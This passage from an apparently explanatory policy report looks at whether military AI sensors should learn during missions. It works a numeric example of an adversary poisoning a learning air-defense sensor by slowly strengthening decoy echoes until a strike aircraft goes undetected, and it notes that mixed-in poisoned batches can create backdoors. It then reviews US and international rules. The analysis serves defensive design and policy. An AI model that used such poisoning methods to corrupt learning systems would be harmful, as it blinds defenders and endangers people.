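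Invented numbers show where people who disagree about the premise are likely to differ. Suppose that conditions change badly in three missions out of ten, and that adapting at once then prevents 8 units of damage, so $G$ is 2.4. If a successful manipulation of an air defense system does 100 units of damage and $V$ is zero, learning is worthwhile as long as $p$ is below 2.4%. For a robot that only risks getting stuck in a ditch, $H$ might be 5, and the threshold would rise to 48%. No available data can pin down $p$ to within a few percentage points, so the premise is plausible for air defense but weak for the robot.

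How far learning invalidates earlier tests also depends on the design. A test result applies only to the version tested, and learning changes the model. Without a limit on that change, further learning could change any earlier result, but a limit keeps some results valid. If the stored level can move by at most 6 either way from its approved value of 10, and the sensor raises the alarm at 10 above the stored level, then the threshold always lies between 14 and 26. Tests with echoes below 14 or above 26 would give the same result at any stored level within the limit, so only tests with echoes in between need repeating.

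#### The fixed weakness of a frozen model

Supporters of in-mission learning also argue that an enemy can keep exploiting a frozen model's mistake until the next version. For example, enemy aircraft could repeatedly fly a route behind a ridge where their echo stays below the detection threshold.

But learning does not necessarily close that gap. A sensor that classifies the weak echo as harmless raises its background level and widens the gap. To learn correctly, it needs information that the object was hostile, which usually comes from people after the strike. A jammer is better placed because it can detect within seconds that a technique has stopped working, but its feedback is also the easiest for the enemy to fake.

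An army can vary its systems without letting them learn in the field. It can approve several versions and switch between them at irregular times, so that a route the enemy tested on Monday may not work on Tuesday. This works only if the versions have different weaknesses, and models trained on similar data often have the same ones. The objection therefore justifies some kind of variation, but in-mission learning is only one way to provide it.

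### What retraining between missions adds

Retraining between missions does not keep poisoned data out, because the log sent back to base contains the same staged flights, with the same labels, that a system learning in the air would have used. The result can be worse in some ways, since a bad version reaches the whole fleet on release day and stays until the next release, whereas a false background level in a single cell fades within hours after the drone leaves. Mixing a suspicious batch with clean data can also create a backdoor that the batch alone would not have produced.

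Retraining does give engineers time to find out more. They can correct a label from Monday after examining a wreck found on Wednesday. If an armed Gerbera turns up before the release date, they learn that the label "harmless" was true of the last fifty but doesn't predict whether the next will be armed. They can also compare the log with other sources. For example, a weather radar might show clear skies over a cell where the sensor recorded hours of strong returns.

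Testing is easier too. Replaying a recording of a strike aircraft with an echo of 40 would immediately expose a version whose alarm threshold had crept up to 40. If the evidence is inconclusive, the engineers can leave the old version in service, whereas with in-mission learning a change takes effect unless something stops it.

Delaying updates brings these benefits only if someone checks the new versions. The traffic detector that Rubinstein's team poisoned retrained only once a week, but nobody reviewed the new version, so the attacker only had to be patient. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request cut the proposed budget of its operational test office by two thirds, while draft legislation would make the same office responsible for checking autonomous systems against adaptive adversaries. If the office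 can't keep up, new versions may arrive late, or on time with less testing.

### One attack on four designs

The fixed-margin version of the air-defense sensor allows a direct comparison of the designs. In one cell, the stored level is 10, and the sensor raises the alarm when a return exceeds that level by more than 10. A return arrives every ten seconds, and the learning designs have a window of 1,000 returns.

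At dusk the enemy stations a drone in the cell, with equipment that precisely controls the strength of its echo. The drone's returns replace all others there. They start at 20 and grow a little stronger each time, at exactly the pace that a freely learning sensor would accept. After five and a half hours and 2,000 returns, a strike aircraft with an echo of 40 flies through the cell.

The last column of the table describes a different night, with no enemy, because a sensor also has to work in ordinary weather. A belt of rain raises the average harmless return from 10 to 16, with a standard deviation of 3. In dry weather, each design produces about four false alarms a day in this cell. The design with fixed limits may move its stored level by up to 6.

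| Design | What happens during the attack | Strongest echo that passes by the end | False alarms per hour, three hours into the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The drone's second return sets off the alarm; the sensor detects the aircraft | 20 | 33 |
| Retrained between missions | The same | 20 | 33 |
| Learning within fixed limits | The drone sets off the alarm after an hour and 40 minutes; the sensor detects the aircraft | 26 | 1.5 |
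| Learning freely | No alarm; the aircraft passes | 40 | 1.5 |

Learning within limits does well here. It handles the rain as well as free learning does, and it exposes the drone, because the enemy keeps strengthening its returns after the sensor has stopped adapting. Its weakness is that an aircraft with a smaller echo of 25, which would set off the alarm on a frozen sensor, can now get through. The rain also happened to fit within the limit. If heavier rain raised the average to 22, the sensor would be stuck at a level of 16 and raise 33 false alarms an hour again.

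The frozen sensor detects the aircraft but may be close to useless in the rain. An alarm every two minutes in one cell can lead crews to turn a system off or ignore it, and the attack would then succeed even though the sensor itself had not changed. The crew could raise the threshold by hand for the night, which would be a change during the mission, but one made by a person.

The danger to the retrained sensor comes later, when engineers update its stored level. Suppose the enemy knows that the sensor is frozen at night, keeps its returns just below the alarm, and leaves after 2,000 returns. If the engineers average all 8,640 of the day's returns from that cell and check nothing, the stored level in the next version rises from 10 to 12.3. Repeating this every night would bring the level close to 13 and the threshold close to 23, but no further, because most of each day's returns would still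 be clean. To hide the aircraft this way, the enemy would have to occupy the cell more than two thirds of the time.

Most of that protection comes from averaging over a full day, which a sensor that learns freely could also do. With a window of 8,640 returns instead of 1,000, the nightly drone could never push the sensor's level much above 14. But the sensor would then take more than two days to make 90% of its adjustment to a change in the weather, and by then the rain would probably have passed.

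The attack is close to ideal for the enemy, which controls every return in the cell. If more than a third of the returns were clean, the freely learning sensor would normally detect the aircraft too. The comparison therefore shows how each design fails under conditions that are bad for it, but not how often those conditions occur. In this comparison, a limit removes the worst outcome with only a modest drawback, and the argument against in-mission learning applies much more strongly to free learning than to learning within limits.

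### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It has no rule specifically about learning in the field, but after a system has passed its initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate checks and tests to make sure critical safety features have not deteriorated. The head of the Pentagon's operational test office directs this work.

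Whether that rule forbids in-mission learning depends on what counts as a change. If every update to a stored level counts, a sensor that learns from a return every ten seconds would need 8,640 rounds of testing a day for each cell, which would in effect ban such learning. But arguably the approved system includes its learning rule, so a new stored level is normal operation, like a new reading on a gauge. The directive requires suitable tests of each new "operating state," defined as a variable or list of variables reflecting the system's status. A stored background level arguably fits that definition, though the test office decides what testing is necessary. Learning within limits would be easier to reconcile with the rule, since testers could examine the whole permitted range once.

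Three senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. A change in enemy tactics can therefore trigger a new review even if the software is unchanged.

The directive requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries and designers to make them resist spoofing, and it lists jamming and decoys among the causes of failure. These provisions apply both to an enemy that fools a system and to one that influences what it learns, without distinguishing the two. The directive also requires tests to confirm that a system's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data," which fits quick retraining better than learning without review.

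Many of the systems that could learn false lessons fall outside the directive. It does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, which would leave out a patrol planner, a staff assistant and probably a radar that only warns a crew. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they fire only at equipment, although the testing rules still apply. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

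#### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. A new text could settle whether a learned change counts as a change to the system.

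The memorandum orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This comes close to describing poisoning, since an enemy that teaches a sensor to ignore a corridor has modified the system in this way. Read literally, the order would rule out unrestricted in-mission learning wherever the enemy supplies enough of the data.

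The memorandum's drafters probably had something else in mind, because it proposes "contractual clauses or other means," and a contract can bind a software supplier but not an enemy. The memorandum also presses agencies to adopt AI faster and remove barriers to deployment, and it orders them to start exchanging data and models within 120 days. That exchange would give engineers more sources to compare, but it could also spread a poisoned dataset from one agency to another.

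The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require weapons to have limits on their targets, actions, area and duration, which a system "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization." A system that has learned from slow decoys to fire at harmless drones would arguably break this rule, because it has expanded its targets. But the rule would miss a system that has learned to ignore a strike aircraft, since that expands nothing, so it would protect bystanders better than the defender's own troops.

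Schiff's bill would also require systems to show operators, in near real time, the quality and sufficiency of the data the systems rely on. The sensor in the example could, for instance, display a warning that nearly all the recent returns in one cell came from a single object.

A second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put the directive's rule on testing later changes into law. It would also require monitoring for changes in a system's "data inputs" that could contribute to failure, and would make each approval valid for three years. Unless the testing rule covered each learned change, a weapon that learned freely could differ from the approved version for nearly all of those three years.

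As introduced, the bill has a gap where the risk is high. Its testing rules apply only to systems under its general policy, which excludes any operator-supervised weapon that intercepts sudden or massed attacks by equipment. An air-defense system facing a swarm of drones fits that description. The current directive exempts such weapons from senior review but still requires testing, so on this point the bill would be looser than the policy it is meant to strengthen.

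In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included language that largely follows this bill in its draft of the annual defense policy act. Liang reports that the draft would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Investigators could search this record for cases where several sensors missed aircraft after similar harmless flights. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the proposal would pass the full Congress.

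### International positions

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It addresses learning in the field more directly than the US directive does. Under the declaration, states should ensure, through monitoring or similar processes, that self-learning or continuously updating systems have not lost critical safety features. The declaration isn't legally binding, and this provision covers the loss of safety features from any cause. Monitoring alone would be a weak safeguard against an enemy that keeps each change small.

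States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and a group of government experts has met since 2017. The UN aimed to have a binding treaty by 2026 but had none by July, partly because, according to Just Security, governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* attributes the growing calls for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns, which would apply even if no enemy tampered with a system.

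Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It bases this on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and limit harm to civilians. A weapon that learns freely would have trouble meeting the ICRC's standard even in peaceful surroundings, though one that learns within tested limits might meet it.

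France's defense ethics committee, an advisory body, reached a similar position in 2021 from the standpoint of command. It opposed lethal systems that can change their own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the framework commanders have set. The wording does not rule out a system that adjusts itself within that framework.

In papers it submitted to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it considers unacceptable. One is "evolution," which means that a device learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect. The other four are that the weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped once started and kills indiscriminately. If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five, a learning weapon with an off switch would be acceptable, and so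 would a learning sensor that doesn't fire anything.
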